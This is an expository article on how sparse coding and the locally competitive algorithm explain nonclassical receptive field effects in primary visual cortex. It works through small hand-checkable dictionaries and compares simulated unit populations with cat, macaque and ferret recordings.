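# Nonclassical receptive field effects explained by sparse coding inference

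## Receptive fields, the responses they fail to explain, and sparse coding

A neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes, fires when a certain pattern of light falls on a certain part of the retina. The region and pattern of light that change its firing when they appear alone make up its classical receptive field. This field predicts the neuron's response to simple images fairly well, but is less accurate for richer images. For example, a neuron can respond strongly to a short bar of light and then more weakly as the bar gets longer, even though the added length has no effect when shown alone. Neuroscientists call such responses nonclassical receptive field effects when the classical receptive field followed by a fixed output curve cannot explain them.

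One proposed explanation is sparse coding, in which V1 represents each image with few active neurons. Neurons with similar receptive fields therefore compete, and a neuron is suppressed when others represent its part of the image better. Rival accounts attribute the effects to general gain control, to neurons that signal prediction errors, or to processing before signals reach the cortex. The sparse coding explanation also implies that a unit's measured response can differ from the pattern it represents. This also matters for research on artificial neural networks, which uses a related method, the sparse autoencoder, to break a network's activity into interpretable features.

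### Mapping a simple cell

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded from single cells in the striate cortex (V1) while shining small spots of light on the retinas of anesthetized cats. They marked a region "on" where a spot raised the firing rate, and "off" where it suppressed firing or where the cell fired as the light went off. They observed 45 cells for two to nine hours each.

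The regions were long and narrow and lay side by side. The effects of light added up within a region and cancelled between regions of opposite type. One cell responded weakly to a one-degree spot at the center of its field and not at all to an eight-degree spot that covered the whole field. It responded strongly to a vertical slit, one degree by eight, because the slit filled the central "on" region and left the flanks dark. The same slit turned horizontal had no effect, since most of it lay on the antagonistic flanks.

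Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, studied a larger series of 303 cells and classed 233 as "simple". A simple cell had separate on and off regions that obeyed the two rules, and the experimenter could use its map to predict qualitatively how it would respond to spots of other shapes, still or moving. For 117 of the 233 cells, Hubel and Wiesel had worked mainly with moving stimuli and were less certain of the maps.

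The linear-nonlinear model turns the map into arithmetic. Let x be the image, with each pixel's brightness measured from a gray background, and let w be the filter, a list of weights that are positive in the on regions, negative in the off regions and zero elsewhere. The response is

r = f(w · x)

where w · x multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the products, and f is a fixed output curve. A common choice for f gives zero below a threshold and rises above it, since a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. All the model's predictions come from this one sum. Light that falls on pixels of zero weight changes nothing. A rise in contrast, the difference between the light and dark parts of a pattern, only scales the sum up. And when two patterns lie on top of each other, their separate sums add.

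To estimate the filter, later experimenters showed a cell random noise and averaged the images that came just before each spike. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, a review of such models by Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), describes this method. If the cell is linear-nonlinear and the noise is Gaussian, the average is proportional to w, but this isn't guaranteed for real cells. *Evidence for the intrinsically nonlinear nature of receptive fields in vision* (2020) points out that the estimated filter changes with the set of stimuli used, so the measured receptive field depends partly on the experimenter's choice of stimuli.

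The model is still useful. According to the studies that Carandini and colleagues review, a simple cell's map accurately predicts which orientation and stripe width will drive the cell best. It is less accurate for patterns that drive the cell less well, and it overestimates how broadly the cell responds around its best orientation. A threshold in f corrects much of that error. Results on natural images are mixed. In one ferret experiment they describe, a purely linear prediction correlated at 0.73 with a cell's responses to 500 photographs, but this was the best-predicted cell in the study. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019) found that deep neural networks substantially outperformed a linear-nonlinear model in awake monkeys. The linear-nonlinear model is missing something systematic, and experiments with simpler stimuli show more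 clearly what it is.

### Four effects

End-stopping is a fall in response when a bar grows past a certain length. Hubel and Wiesel described it in 1965 in two areas of the cat's cortex beyond V1, and reported it in macaque V1 in *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex* (1968). In 53 of 272 cells, a line that extended beyond the activating region at one or both ends evoked a much weaker response, and a long enough line usually evoked none. They thought the true share might well be higher, because they had not varied line length systematically in the early experiments. They classed these cells separately as "hypercomplex", but end-stopping was later recorded in simple cells as well. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) repeats many of these experiments on a simulated network. It also replots the length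 curve of an end-stopped cell from the cat, whose response rises while the bar fills the field, peaks, and then declines.

The linear-nonlinear model predicts the rise in response as the bar lengthens, but not the decline that follows. Once the bar covers the field, any further length falls on pixels of zero weight, so the curve should go flat. Giving the filter negative weights beyond the ends of the field could produce the decline, because extra light there would subtract from the sum. But those weights would also make darkness there excitatory. Adding dark extensions to a short light bar would then raise the response, and the end zones would act as ordinary off regions.

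Surround suppression is the same kind of failure in two dimensions. Experimenters usually show a grating, a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes, drifting behind a circular window at the cell's preferred orientation (the one that evokes the strongest response). As the window widens, the response rises until the grating covers the classical receptive field. In many cells it then falls, whereas the model again predicts a plateau. Carandini and colleagues credit Blakemore and Tobin (1972) and Maffei and Fiorentini (1976) with the first descriptions of such influences from outside the receptive field.

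Two further observations make surround suppression harder to explain. First, the window size that gives the strongest response is larger at low contrast than at high contrast. Under the linear-nonlinear model it should not change, because contrast scales the sum for every window by the same factor. Second, the suppression depends on what the surround contains. Stripes parallel to the preferred orientation usually suppress the response most, while perpendicular stripes suppress it less and sometimes even strengthen it. It is less clear how common suppression is. Zhu and Rozell cite studies of cats and monkeys in which a large share of cells showed little suppression, and others in which most cells showed a good deal. They suspect that the results differ because the animals were prepared differently.

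Cross-orientation suppression needs no light outside the classical receptive field. When a grating at the preferred orientation is overlaid with a second grating, the mask, at another orientation, often a right angle, the response drops. A weighted sum doesn't predict this drop. The mask alone evokes little or no response, so its weighted sum should be close to zero and adding it should leave the response unchanged. Carandini and colleagues cite Bonds (1989) and DeAngelis and colleagues (1992) for this finding. *Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural Measures* (2021) combined two perpendicular gratings at five contrasts each while recording from V1 in two monkeys. At an example recording site, the non-preferred grating produced a negligible response at every contrast, but at 50 percent contrast it clearly reduced the response to the preferred one.

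Individual cells differ considerably in how they respond to a mask. In *The geometry of masking in neural populations* (2019), a mask silenced some cells completely and scaled down the responses of others. Other cells hardly changed or responded more strongly, and a few that had been nearly silent fired vigorously once the mask appeared. The suppressive pattern also does not have to be perpendicular. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) searched for the images that activate macaque V1 neurons least, and found specific combinations of orientation, stripe width, phase and size that differ systematically from the features that activate the neurons most. The variety among cells is harder for a theory to explain than the average drop in response, because a suppressive signal that is the same for all cells would not produce it.

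Carandini and colleagues warn against confusing suppression by a mask with suppression from the surround, and cite evidence that different mechanisms produce them. In sparse coding, both result from one computation, so this evidence is relevant to the theory but does not refute it. Zhu and Rozell stress that their model specifies what the cortex computes, and that several circuits could carry out the computation.

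### Contrast and the iceberg effect

The last of the four effects is contrast-invariant orientation tuning. An orientation tuning curve plots a cell's response against the orientation of a grating. In many V1 cells, the curve grows taller as contrast rises but keeps its width, whereas under the model the width should change. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* (2019) takes its examples from recordings by Skottun and colleagues in cats and by Alitto and Usrey in ferrets.

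A cell with a threshold should instead respond to a wider range of orientations as contrast increases. The cell spikes only when its weighted sum exceeds the threshold. Higher contrast scales up the sum at every orientation but leaves the threshold unchanged, so the sum exceeds the threshold at more orientations.

As an invented example, suppose the weighted sum follows a bell curve over orientation with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and the threshold is half the peak that a faint grating produces. The cell then fires for orientations within about 24 degrees of the best one. If the contrast quadruples, the threshold is only an eighth of the new peak, and the cell fires within about 41 degrees. Measured at half the height of the response curve, the tuning widens from about 15 degrees on either side to about 21.

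Without a threshold, the model's tuning is too broad, and with one, the tuning broadens as contrast rises. But if f raises the positive part of the sum to a fixed power, contrast multiplies the whole response curve by a constant and the width does not change. Carandini and colleagues draw their basic simple cell with one such function, squaring. Contrast-invariant tuning is therefore evidence against a hard threshold but not against every linear-nonlinear model, so it is weaker evidence for competition between neurons than the three suppressive effects are.

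The contrast invariance of orientation tuning may also depend on how long the grating stays on. Nowak and Barone (2009), in *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells*, noted that earlier studies showed each grating for as long as four seconds, which gave cells time to adapt to its contrast. They showed marmosets gratings for 200 milliseconds each, about as long as the eye rests on one point, and mixed the contrasts at random. Under these conditions, tuning was narrower at intermediate contrast than at high contrast.

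### Sparse coding

The linear-nonlinear model begins with one cell and asks what it does to an image. Sparse coding begins with the image and asks how a whole population of units could describe it. It treats an image x as a weighted sum of patterns plus noise:

x = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₙφₙ + noise

Each pattern φᵢ is a dictionary element, a small image that unit i adds to the reconstruction. The coefficient aᵢ is the activity of that unit, and Zhu and Rozell read it as a neuron's firing rate. To encode an image is to find the coefficients that minimize the cost

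E = ½ ‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0.

The first term is half the squared reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second is the total activity multiplied by λ. Increasing λ reduces the number of active units but makes the reconstruction less accurate. If the noise is Gaussian and each coefficient follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, then the coefficients that minimize E are the most probable explanation of the image. In that case, λ equals the variance of the noise divided by the average size of a coefficient.

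A bar of light shows how the sparsity penalty affects which elements are used. Suppose three dictionary elements are short bars that lie end to end, a fourth is a single bar as long as all three together, and all four have unit length as vectors. An image made of the three short bars, each with coefficient 1, can be reconstructed perfectly in two ways. Using the three short elements gives a penalty of 3λ. Using the long element alone, with a coefficient of √3, or about 1.73, gives a penalty of 1.73λ. The code with the lower penalty therefore uses the long element and leaves the three short ones at zero, even though each of them matches part of the image exactly.

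Such choices arise because the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more elements than the image has pixels. Many sets of coefficients can reproduce the same image, and the penalty on activity selects among them. Zhu and Rozell used a dictionary about four times overcomplete. The coefficients are nonnegative because firing rates are nonnegative. Zhu and Rozell therefore add the negative of every element to the dictionary as a separate unit, so that the model can still subtract a pattern.

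They also whiten their images before encoding them. Neighboring pixels in a natural scene tend to have similar brightness, so broad, gradual variations carry far more of the signal's power than fine detail does. Whitening evens out the power and removes these correlations between pairs of pixels. It roughly approximates the processing in the retina.

The dictionary elements can be learned from images instead of drawn by hand. Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996, and in a longer paper in 1997, that a dictionary trained to give sparse descriptions of natural image patches develops localized, oriented patterns of light and dark stripes. These look much like the maps that Hubel and Wiesel had made of simple cells. The result is the main reason to take sparse coding seriously as a theory of V1, but it concerns the shape of receptive fields and does not establish whether the units of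 a sparse code also respond as cortical neurons do when a bar grows longer or a mask appears.

The equation for the image is linear in the coefficients, so doubling a coefficient doubles that unit's pattern in the reconstruction, whatever the other units do. Inferring the coefficients from the image is not linear. If no two dictionary elements overlapped, E could be minimized one unit at a time, and a unit whose dictionary element has length 1 would respond with φᵢ · x − λ, or with zero where that is negative. This is a linear-nonlinear neuron with the dictionary element as its filter and λ as its threshold, and it would show none of the three suppressive effects. But an overcomplete dictionary has more elements than there are perpendicular directions, so some elements must overlap, and the best value of one coefficient then depends on the others.

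## The case for competition: how sparse inference changes a unit's response

To find the best value of one coefficient, aᵢ, hold the others fixed and subtract their patterns from the image. The remainder is what unit i can still help to describe. If φᵢ has length 1, the cost E is lowest when aᵢ equals the inner product of φᵢ with this remainder, minus λ, or zero where that is negative. Multiplying out the inner product gives

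aᵢ = max(0, bᵢ − Σ Gᵢⱼaⱼ − λ)

where the sum runs over all the other units j. The term bᵢ = φᵢ · x is the unit's feedforward drive, the match between the image and its dictionary element before any competition. Gᵢⱼ = φᵢ · φⱼ is the overlap of two elements. Only the sum in the middle separates this unit from a linear-nonlinear neuron, so all of its nonclassical behavior comes from that sum.

### The locally competitive algorithm

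Every unit has an equation of this kind, and all the equations must hold at once. The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) is a recurrent network that reaches the solution by letting the units adjust to one another over time. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, write it in the following form, again with the sum over all the other units:

τ duᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σ Gᵢⱼaⱼ − uᵢ

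aᵢ = uᵢ − λ if uᵢ > λ, and 0 otherwise

The variable uᵢ is an internal state, comparable to a neuron's membrane potential, and aᵢ is the unit's output. Three terms change the state. The feedforward drive comes from the image and stays constant for a fixed image. The activity of the other units, weighted by their overlap with unit i, is subtracted from this drive. The last term is a leak that pulls the state back toward zero. The time constant τ sets how fast the state changes. The second line is a soft threshold. A state below λ produces no output, and a state above λ produces an output equal to the state minus λ.

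When the states stop changing, the left side of the first line is zero, and the two lines reduce to the equation for the best coefficients. The settled network's code therefore minimizes the sparse coding objective. Zhu and Rozell ran their simulated experiments on this network.

The sign of the overlap, or inner product, between two units' elements determines whether one unit inhibits or excites the other. If the elements resemble each other, their overlap is positive. Activity in one unit then accounts for part of the image that the other would match, so the other unit's state falls. If the overlap is negative, one element tends to be dark where the other is light. Adding the first element makes the reconstruction too dark in those places, and the second unit's state rises because it can correct the error. If the overlap is zero, the units have no direct effect on each other.

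Paiton and colleagues call this a population nonlinearity because a unit's output depends on the whole layer. The linear-nonlinear model instead uses a pointwise nonlinearity, which acts on each unit's weighted sum separately. In their longer paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field had already noted that a sparse code with overlapping elements uses only the elements it needs for a given image, so its responses deviate from linear ones. They offered this as a possible explanation for weak nonlinearities in simple cells.

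A unit has a definite response only if a single code minimizes the sparse coding objective. Statisticians call this minimization the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The lasso allows negative coefficients, which is equivalent to giving the negative of every element its own unit. Tibshirani (2012) explains in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* that several solutions can tie when there are more elements than pixels. Tied solutions have the same reconstruction and total activity, but divide that activity differently among the units. A tie requires an exact coincidence among the elements, so the solution is unique with probability one if the entries of the dictionary come from a continuous probability distribution.

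### Two overlapping units

When exactly two units are active, their two equations are easy to solve. Let g be their overlap. Then

a₁ = ((b₁ − λ) − g(b₂ − λ)) / (1 − g²)

and the formula for a₂ is the same with the subscripts exchanged. It is the two-element case of a general formula that Tibshirani gives for any fixed set of active elements.

Suppose that λ is 0.1 and both drives are 1. With no overlap, each unit responds at 0.9. With an overlap of 0.5, each responds at (0.9 − 0.45)/0.75 = 0.6, because both contribute to describing the same part of the image. With an overlap of −0.5, each responds at (0.9 + 0.45)/0.75 = 1.8, because their contributions partly cancel and each must respond more strongly to compensate.

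The formula applies only while both units' responses are positive. Unit 1 stops responding once g(b₂ − λ) reaches b₁ − λ. With an overlap of 0.5 and b₁ still at 1, this happens when b₂ reaches 1.9, even though unit 1's drive is ten times the threshold. An experimenter recording only from unit 1 would see it respond to one image and not to another, and its filter would not explain the difference.

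This loss of response is called explaining away, a term from the theory of probabilistic inference. *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields* gives the example of a bell, which may mean that a phone is ringing or that someone is at the door. A vibration in the pocket makes the phone more likely and a visitor less likely, even though it is not direct evidence about the door, because the phone call already accounts for the sound. Similarly, a unit's response can fall when light added to the image favors a competing explanation of the light already there.

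While the same units stay active, each response is a linear function of the image plus a constant. The nonlinearity arises when a unit joins or leaves the active set. This also changes the unit's effective filter, the direction in image space along which its response changes fastest. With two active units, unit 1's filter points along φ₁ − gφ₂, which differs from φ₁ whenever the elements overlap.

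The examples below are invented for illustration. Their dictionaries are small enough that a reader can check the arithmetic by hand. All of them set λ to 0.1 and use dictionary elements of length 1.

### End-stopping on four pixels

An example image has four pixels in a row, where 0 is the gray background and 1 is light. The dictionary has two elements. The short one, (0, 1, 1, 0)/√2, covers the middle two pixels, and the long one, (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, covers all four. Their overlap is 2/(2√2), or about 0.71. A bar of light starts on pixel 2 and grows until it fills the row.

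| Pixels covered by the bar | Drive to the short unit | Response of the long unit | Inhibition of the short unit | Response of the short unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 1 to 3 | 1.41 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 4 | 1.41 | 1.90 | 1.34 | 0 |

The short unit's drive doubles as the bar fills its field, then stays at 1.41 as the bar grows longer. The response of a linear-nonlinear neuron with the same filter and threshold would therefore stay at 1.31. The short unit's response instead falls by half when the bar reaches pixel 1, and to zero when the bar covers the row.

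The competition works in both directions. When the bar covers pixels 2 and 3, the long unit has a drive of 1.0, far above the threshold, but the short unit inhibits it by 0.93 and keeps it silent. When the bar covers pixels 1 to 3, neither element fits it exactly and the code uses both. When the bar covers all four pixels, the long element alone fits it exactly. The long unit then inhibits the short unit by 1.34, which leaves the short unit's state at 0.07, just under the threshold.

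Light on pixels 1 and 4 alone gives the short unit no drive, so the unit doesn't respond. An experimenter who mapped the unit with small spots would place its classical receptive field on pixels 2 and 3. The suppression would then appear to come from a region that has no effect by itself, as end-stopping does in recordings.

Zhu and Rozell also split the response of one end-stopped unit, in their much larger network, into feedforward drive and inhibition. The drive leveled off as the bar outgrew the unit's field, while the inhibition kept growing. Most of the inhibition came from units that described the longer bar better and whose elements overlapped this unit's element and lay along the same line.

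Dark extensions on a short light bar are a harder test because they raise the response of a filter with negative weights beyond the bar's ends. They don't change the short unit's response in the two-element dictionary. If pixels 1 and 4 are dark (−1) and pixels 2 and 3 are light, the short unit's drive is still 1.41 and the long unit's is zero, so the short unit still responds at 1.31.

This result depends on the dictionary having no element for darkness. If the dictionary also includes the negative of each element, as Zhu and Rozell's does, the image with dark ends activates the unit for the negative long element, even though that unit's feedforward drive is zero. The negative long element's overlap with the short element is −0.71, so their units excite each other, and the short unit's response rises to 2.49. The dark ends now excite the short unit much as they would excite a filter with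 negative end zones.

Adding four more units, each representing light or dark on a single end pixel, removes the effect. The units for dark end pixels account for the dark extensions, and the short unit responds at 1.31 again. It still does not respond when the light bar covers the whole row. So competition can produce end-stopping without making darkness beyond the ends excitatory, but only if other units represent that darkness well.

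### Cross-orientation suppression with three elements

Let V be a vertical grating and H a horizontal one, with an inner product of zero. A third element, P = (V + H)/√2, is the plaid made by adding the two at equal contrast. Its overlap with each grating is about 0.71. The image is V + mH, where m is the contrast of the horizontal mask. The drive to the vertical unit is 1 at every mask contrast.

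With no mask, the vertical unit responds at 0.90 and the other two units are silent. With a mask contrast of 0.5, the plaid unit's drive is 1.06. The code then combines the vertical element with the plaid, and the vertical unit's response is

(0.9 − 0.71 × 0.96)/0.5 = 0.44

before rounding the inputs, while the plaid unit responds at 0.65. With a mask contrast of 1, the plaid unit fits the image exactly and responds at 1.31, and the vertical unit falls silent.

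The sparsity penalty causes the switch. At equal contrast, V and H together can describe the image as well as P can, but they need a total activity of 1.8, compared with 1.31 for P. The total objective E, which inference minimizes, is 0.19 for the pair and about 0.14 for P.

If P is missing from the dictionary, the vertical unit responds at 0.90 at every mask contrast, because its element doesn't overlap the horizontal one and no other unit can take over its part of the image. Sparse coding therefore predicts cross-orientation suppression only where some elements match combinations of the preferred pattern and the mask better than the separate patterns do. Units in the same population should also differ in how strongly a mask affects them, since each has its own set of overlapping neighbors. In V1 recordings, a mask silences some cells and hardly affects others.

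In this example, the mask subtracts from the vertical unit's response instead of scaling it. Once the plaid unit is active, equal increases in mask contrast lower the vertical unit's response by equal amounts until it reaches zero. A given mask therefore removes a larger fraction of the response to a weak grating than to a strong one. When the vertical grating has a contrast of 2, a mask contrast of 0.5 lowers the response from 1.90 to 1.44, a loss of about a quarter. When the grating has a contrast of 1, the same mask removes about half of the response.

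All these values describe a network that has settled, and settling can take a long time. Suppose the LCA starts with every state at zero and receives the plaid with both gratings at contrast 1. The plaid unit crosses the threshold first, and the two grating units cross it soon afterward. The vertical unit's response climbs to about 0.4 within two time constants, then takes about 30 time constants to decline to zero. The decline is slow because the pair of gratings and the plaid fit the image equally well, so only the small difference in their sparsity penalties favors the plaid. The vertical unit is only partly suppressed until the network settles, so a simulation's run time has to be specified along with its dictionary.

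### Contrast and the width of tuning

Contrast enters the theory through λ. If an image becomes c times stronger and every coefficient also grows by a factor of c, the squared error grows by c² but the sparsity penalty only by c. Dividing the whole cost by c² leaves the problem for the original image, with λ/c in place of λ. So

response to cx at penalty λ = c × response to x at penalty λ/c

Raising the contrast c is the same as lowering the penalty λ and then scaling up the result. At high contrast, λ/c is close to zero, so doubling the contrast nearly doubles every response, and a tuning curve grows taller with almost no change in shape.

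A single filter with a threshold of λ obeys the same rule, so scaling alone doesn't explain why tuning keeps its width at moderate contrasts. A third example compares this filter with sparse inference. The image is a vector in a plane, whose direction represents a grating's orientation and whose length represents its contrast. The dictionary has 12 unit vectors, one every 30 degrees. The tuning curve is the response of the unit at 0 degrees as the image turns away from it.

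At a contrast of 0.2, the thresholded filter responds at 0.2 cos θ − 0.1. Its response peaks at 0.1 and falls to half of that at 41.4 degrees. At a contrast of 1, the response peaks at 0.9 and falls to half of that at 56.6 degrees. This broadening is called the iceberg effect, and it occurs because the threshold cuts off a smaller share of the curve as contrast rises.

With competition, the neighboring unit at 30 degrees becomes active soon after the image begins to turn toward it. The two-unit formula then simplifies to

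a = 2c sin(30° − θ) − 0.054

The competing unit's half-width is 15.0 degrees at a contrast of 0.2 and 15.4 degrees at a contrast of 1. It approaches a limit of 15.5 degrees as contrast increases, so it is already close to the limit at the lowest contrast. The thresholded filter's half-width has a limit of 60 degrees and is still well below it.

The width stays nearly constant because higher contrast increases both the target's drive at every orientation and the inhibition from the neighbor, which fits a turned image better. Zhu and Rozell propose the same explanation for the invariance in their simulations. The base of the curve still widens somewhat in the example. The response reaches zero at 22.3 degrees at the lower contrast and 28.5 degrees at the higher one, compared with 60.0 and 84.3 degrees for the thresholded filter.

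The spacing of the dictionary sets the width. With a unit every 10 degrees instead of every 30, the half-width would be about 5 degrees. The example therefore explains why the width is stable, but is little help in predicting how wide a real neuron's tuning should be. Competition also sharpens tuning in learned dictionaries, which lack such regular spacing. Paiton and colleagues found that LCA units were more selective for orientation than the units of trained networks with linear or sigmoid (S-shaped) output curves.

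### From bars to surrounds

Zhu and Rozell think surround suppression in their network probably comes from the same competition as end-stopping. A small patch of grating fits the target unit's element well. As the patch grows, other units begin to match parts of it beyond the target's field, and those whose elements overlap the target's inhibit it. Zhu and Rozell could not trace this as directly as they did for end-stopping, because a drifting grating keeps changing the drive to every unit.

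The orientation of the surround affects suppression because it determines which competitors become active. Stripes parallel to the target unit's preferred orientation activate units with similar orientations, whose elements tend to overlap strongly with the target's. Perpendicular stripes mostly activate units whose elements overlap little with the target's, so they suppress it less. Raising the contrast of a parallel surround makes the competitors more active, which increases the suppression.

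Perpendicular stripes can even strengthen a response, which direct inhibition can't explain. Zhu and Rozell suggest that one possible cause of such effects is disinhibition, in which one unit suppresses a second, which then inhibits a third less. Suppose the target has an overlap of 0.5 with a competitor, the competitor has an overlap of 0.5 with a more distant unit, and the target and the distant unit do not overlap. An image that drives the target and the competitor at 1 and the distant unit at 0 gives the first two a response of 0.60 each. If added light raises the distant unit's drive to 1 without changing the other two drives, the competitor's response drops to zero and the target's rises by half, to 0.90.

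In V1, the patch size that evokes the strongest response also depends on contrast, and is larger at low contrast. Zhu and Rozell suggest that competitors respond less at low contrast, so the target's response can keep growing as the patch does. This explanation depends on the threshold, which removes a larger share of a weak drive than of a strong one. Without it, the competitors' responses and the target's own drive would weaken by the same factor, and the best patch size would stay the same.

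For example, suppose a small patch drives only the target, and the drive equals the contrast. A larger patch raises the target's drive to 1.1 times the contrast and gives a competitor a drive of 0.9 times the contrast. The overlap is 0.6. At a contrast of 1, the larger patch lowers the target's response from 0.90 to 0.81. At a contrast of 0.2, the competitor barely exceeds the threshold, and the larger patch raises the target's response from 0.10 to 0.11. The target therefore responds best to the small patch at high contrast and the large patch at low contrast. The best size changes with contrast only if the target's drive still increases a little as the patch grows. In the four-pixel example it doesn't, so the best bar length is the same at every contrast high enough to evoke a response.

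The main weakness of this account of surround suppression is its limited spatial range. Units influence each other directly only if their elements overlap, but most observed contextual effects involve stimuli that extend far beyond a neuron's field. *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects* concludes that competition through overlap can explain only the small part of the observed effects in which the surround is small and close to the field. A chain of overlapping units could carry an influence farther, as in disinhibition, but Zhu and Rozell could not test this because their image patches were too small. They expect effects over much longer distances, such as linking separate line segments into a contour, to depend on long-range connections that their network lacks.

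## Simulated recordings from sparse coding models

Dictionaries of two or three elements show that competition can produce each effect, but not how often it does so in a dictionary learned from natural images, where every element overlaps many others to different degrees. To measure this, modelers study the network much as a physiologist studies an animal. They pick a unit, find the image that drives it best, then change that image one property at a time and record the unit's coefficient.

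### The first tests

Lee, Battle and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind in *Efficient sparse coding algorithms* (2006). Most of their paper concerns speed, because learning a large dictionary was very slow at the time. Their method learned 1,024 elements of 14 by 14 pixels in about two hours, while ordinary gradient descent had found no reasonable dictionary after 24 hours. This dictionary had about five elements for every pixel, so many units could compete to represent the same bar of light.

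To test for end-stopping, they showed the network random bars and kept the bar that activated each unit most. They then varied its length from one pixel up to the largest that fit in the patch. The coefficients of many units peaked at some length and dropped markedly as the bar grew longer. The paper plots these curves without counting the end-stopped units, so it shows that end-stopping occurs in a learned dictionary but not how common it is.

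In the surround test, Lee and colleagues picked 50 units at random, found the best bar for each, and added an aligned bar in the surrounding region. The response fell in 42 of the 50 units, but by more than 10 percent in only 13. They offered sparse coding as a partial explanation of the two effects, which is fair given such modest drops.

In *Sparse coding models demonstrate some non-classical receptive field effects*, Zhu and Rozell (2010) also reproduced contrast-invariant orientation tuning and the way surround suppression varies with a grating's size, orientation and contrast. Their 2013 paper added cross-orientation suppression and compared whole populations of units with published recordings, which is a harder test than finding one unit that behaves like one neuron.

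### Recording from 72 units

The 2013 network encoded 16-by-16-pixel patches with a learned dictionary of 1,024 elements, four times the number of pixels. Zhu and Rozell recorded from 72 units whose elements lay well inside the patch. They treated each unit's dictionary element as its classical receptive field and reported that mapping the units with sparse dots supported this choice.

For each unit, they located the center of the receptive field by hand, then searched sizes, orientations, stripe widths and phases for the still grating that evoked the strongest response. They then copied the protocols of published experiments as closely as they could. Most of those experiments used drifting gratings, so the simulated gratings drifted too, at about three cycles per second. They measured either the average response over a full cycle or the strength of its modulation at the drift rate, depending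 on which measure the original experimenters had used.

Zhu and Rozell simulated a drifting grating as a series of still frames, each lasting 25 integration steps of 1.2 milliseconds. The network's time constant was 12 milliseconds, so each frame lasted 30 milliseconds, or 2.5 time constants, which was too short for the network to settle before the next frame. Still images, such as the bars in the end-stopping test, stayed on for 1,000 steps, or 100 time constants, which was long enough for the network to converge. The sparsity penalty λ was 0.5. They used these settings for every experiment in the main paper.

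Some units matched individual neurons in detail. In one unit, when the central grating was the size that drove it best, a surrounding ring of parallel stripes suppressed the response most, and a perpendicular ring had almost no effect. When Zhu and Rozell enlarged the central grating's radius by one pixel, a nearly perpendicular ring raised the response above its level for the center alone. A macaque neuron that Jones and colleagues recorded in 2002 changed in the same way when its central grating was enlarged beyond the classical receptive field. In another unit, the response to a widening grating fell and then recovered slightly at the largest sizes, as also seen in macaque data.

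Of these effects, they could trace the cause of end-stopping most directly, because the bar stays still. In the end-stopped unit they analyzed, inhibition from collinear competitors caused the response to decline, and excitation from other units contributed little. A long element also silences a short one in the four-pixel example, but here natural images determined the elements and their overlaps.

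### Populations of units and neurons

Zhu and Rozell quantified each effect so that they could compare populations. To get the suppression index, they divided the lowest response to a patch larger than the best size by the peak response and subtracted the result from 1. The index is 0 for a unit that shows no suppression and 1 for a unit that a large patch silences. The expansion ratio compares the best patch size at low contrast with the best size at high contrast. The facilitation ratio is the strongest response across all orientations of the surrounding ring, divided by the response to the center alone.

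| Measure | Sparse coding network | Animal recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change in suppression index between low and high contrast | 0.02 | 0.06 (macaque) |
| Mean expansion of best patch size at low contrast | 1.16 | 2.3 (macaque) |
| Median facilitation ratio, high contrast | 1.15 | 1.44 (macaque) |
| Median facilitation ratio, low contrast | 1.31 | 1.71 (macaque) |
| Mean slope of tuning half-width against contrast, in degrees per percentage point | 0.032 | 0.002 (ferret) |
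| Mean tuning half-width at high contrast, in degrees | 13.9 | 16.1 (ferret) |
| Mean response to plaid divided by response to test grating, low test contrast | 0.59 | 0.11 (cat) |
| Mean response to plaid divided by response to test grating, high test contrast | 0.95 | 0.71 (cat) |

The network matches recordings best on surround suppression. In the cat recordings used for comparison, the largest group of neurons showed no suppression, and the rest were spread fairly evenly across stronger levels of suppression. The network's units had a similar distribution. The average strength of suppression also barely changed with contrast in either the network or macaque recordings. Zhu and Rozell say other functional models have had difficulty producing this property.

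Orientation tuning also matches well. The network's slope of 0.032 is 16 times the ferret's, but both are tiny. Even the network's tuning would widen by only about 3 degrees on either side if contrast rose by 100 percentage points. The comparison excludes five of the 72 units because their small fields contained only one type of region and had very little orientation preference.

On the other measures, the network reproduces the direction of the effects but not their strength. At low contrast, the best patch size grew by 16 percent in the network and by 130 percent in macaques. Zhu and Rozell give several possible reasons. The macaque study estimated size by fitting a curve, while they used the peak of the raw data. Experimenters may also have sampled neurons in a biased way, and a later study of cats found that contrast did not shift the best bar length in as many as 40 percent of neurons.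 The small patches also limit growth, since a unit whose best grating is 8 pixels wide at high contrast can at most double that size within a 16-pixel patch.

The largest mismatch is in cross-orientation suppression. When the test grating was faint, adding the mask removed on average 89 percent of the response in cats but only 41 percent in the network. When the test grating was strong, it removed 29 percent in cats and 5 percent in the network. The network does match the cats in that the mask suppresses responses to faint gratings more, which the three-element example also showed. Zhu and Rozell call the discrepancy small and suggest that it arises because their units, unlike real neurons, do not saturate at high contrast. But a difference of 48 percentage points for faint gratings is substantial, and they did not test whether adding saturation would remove it.

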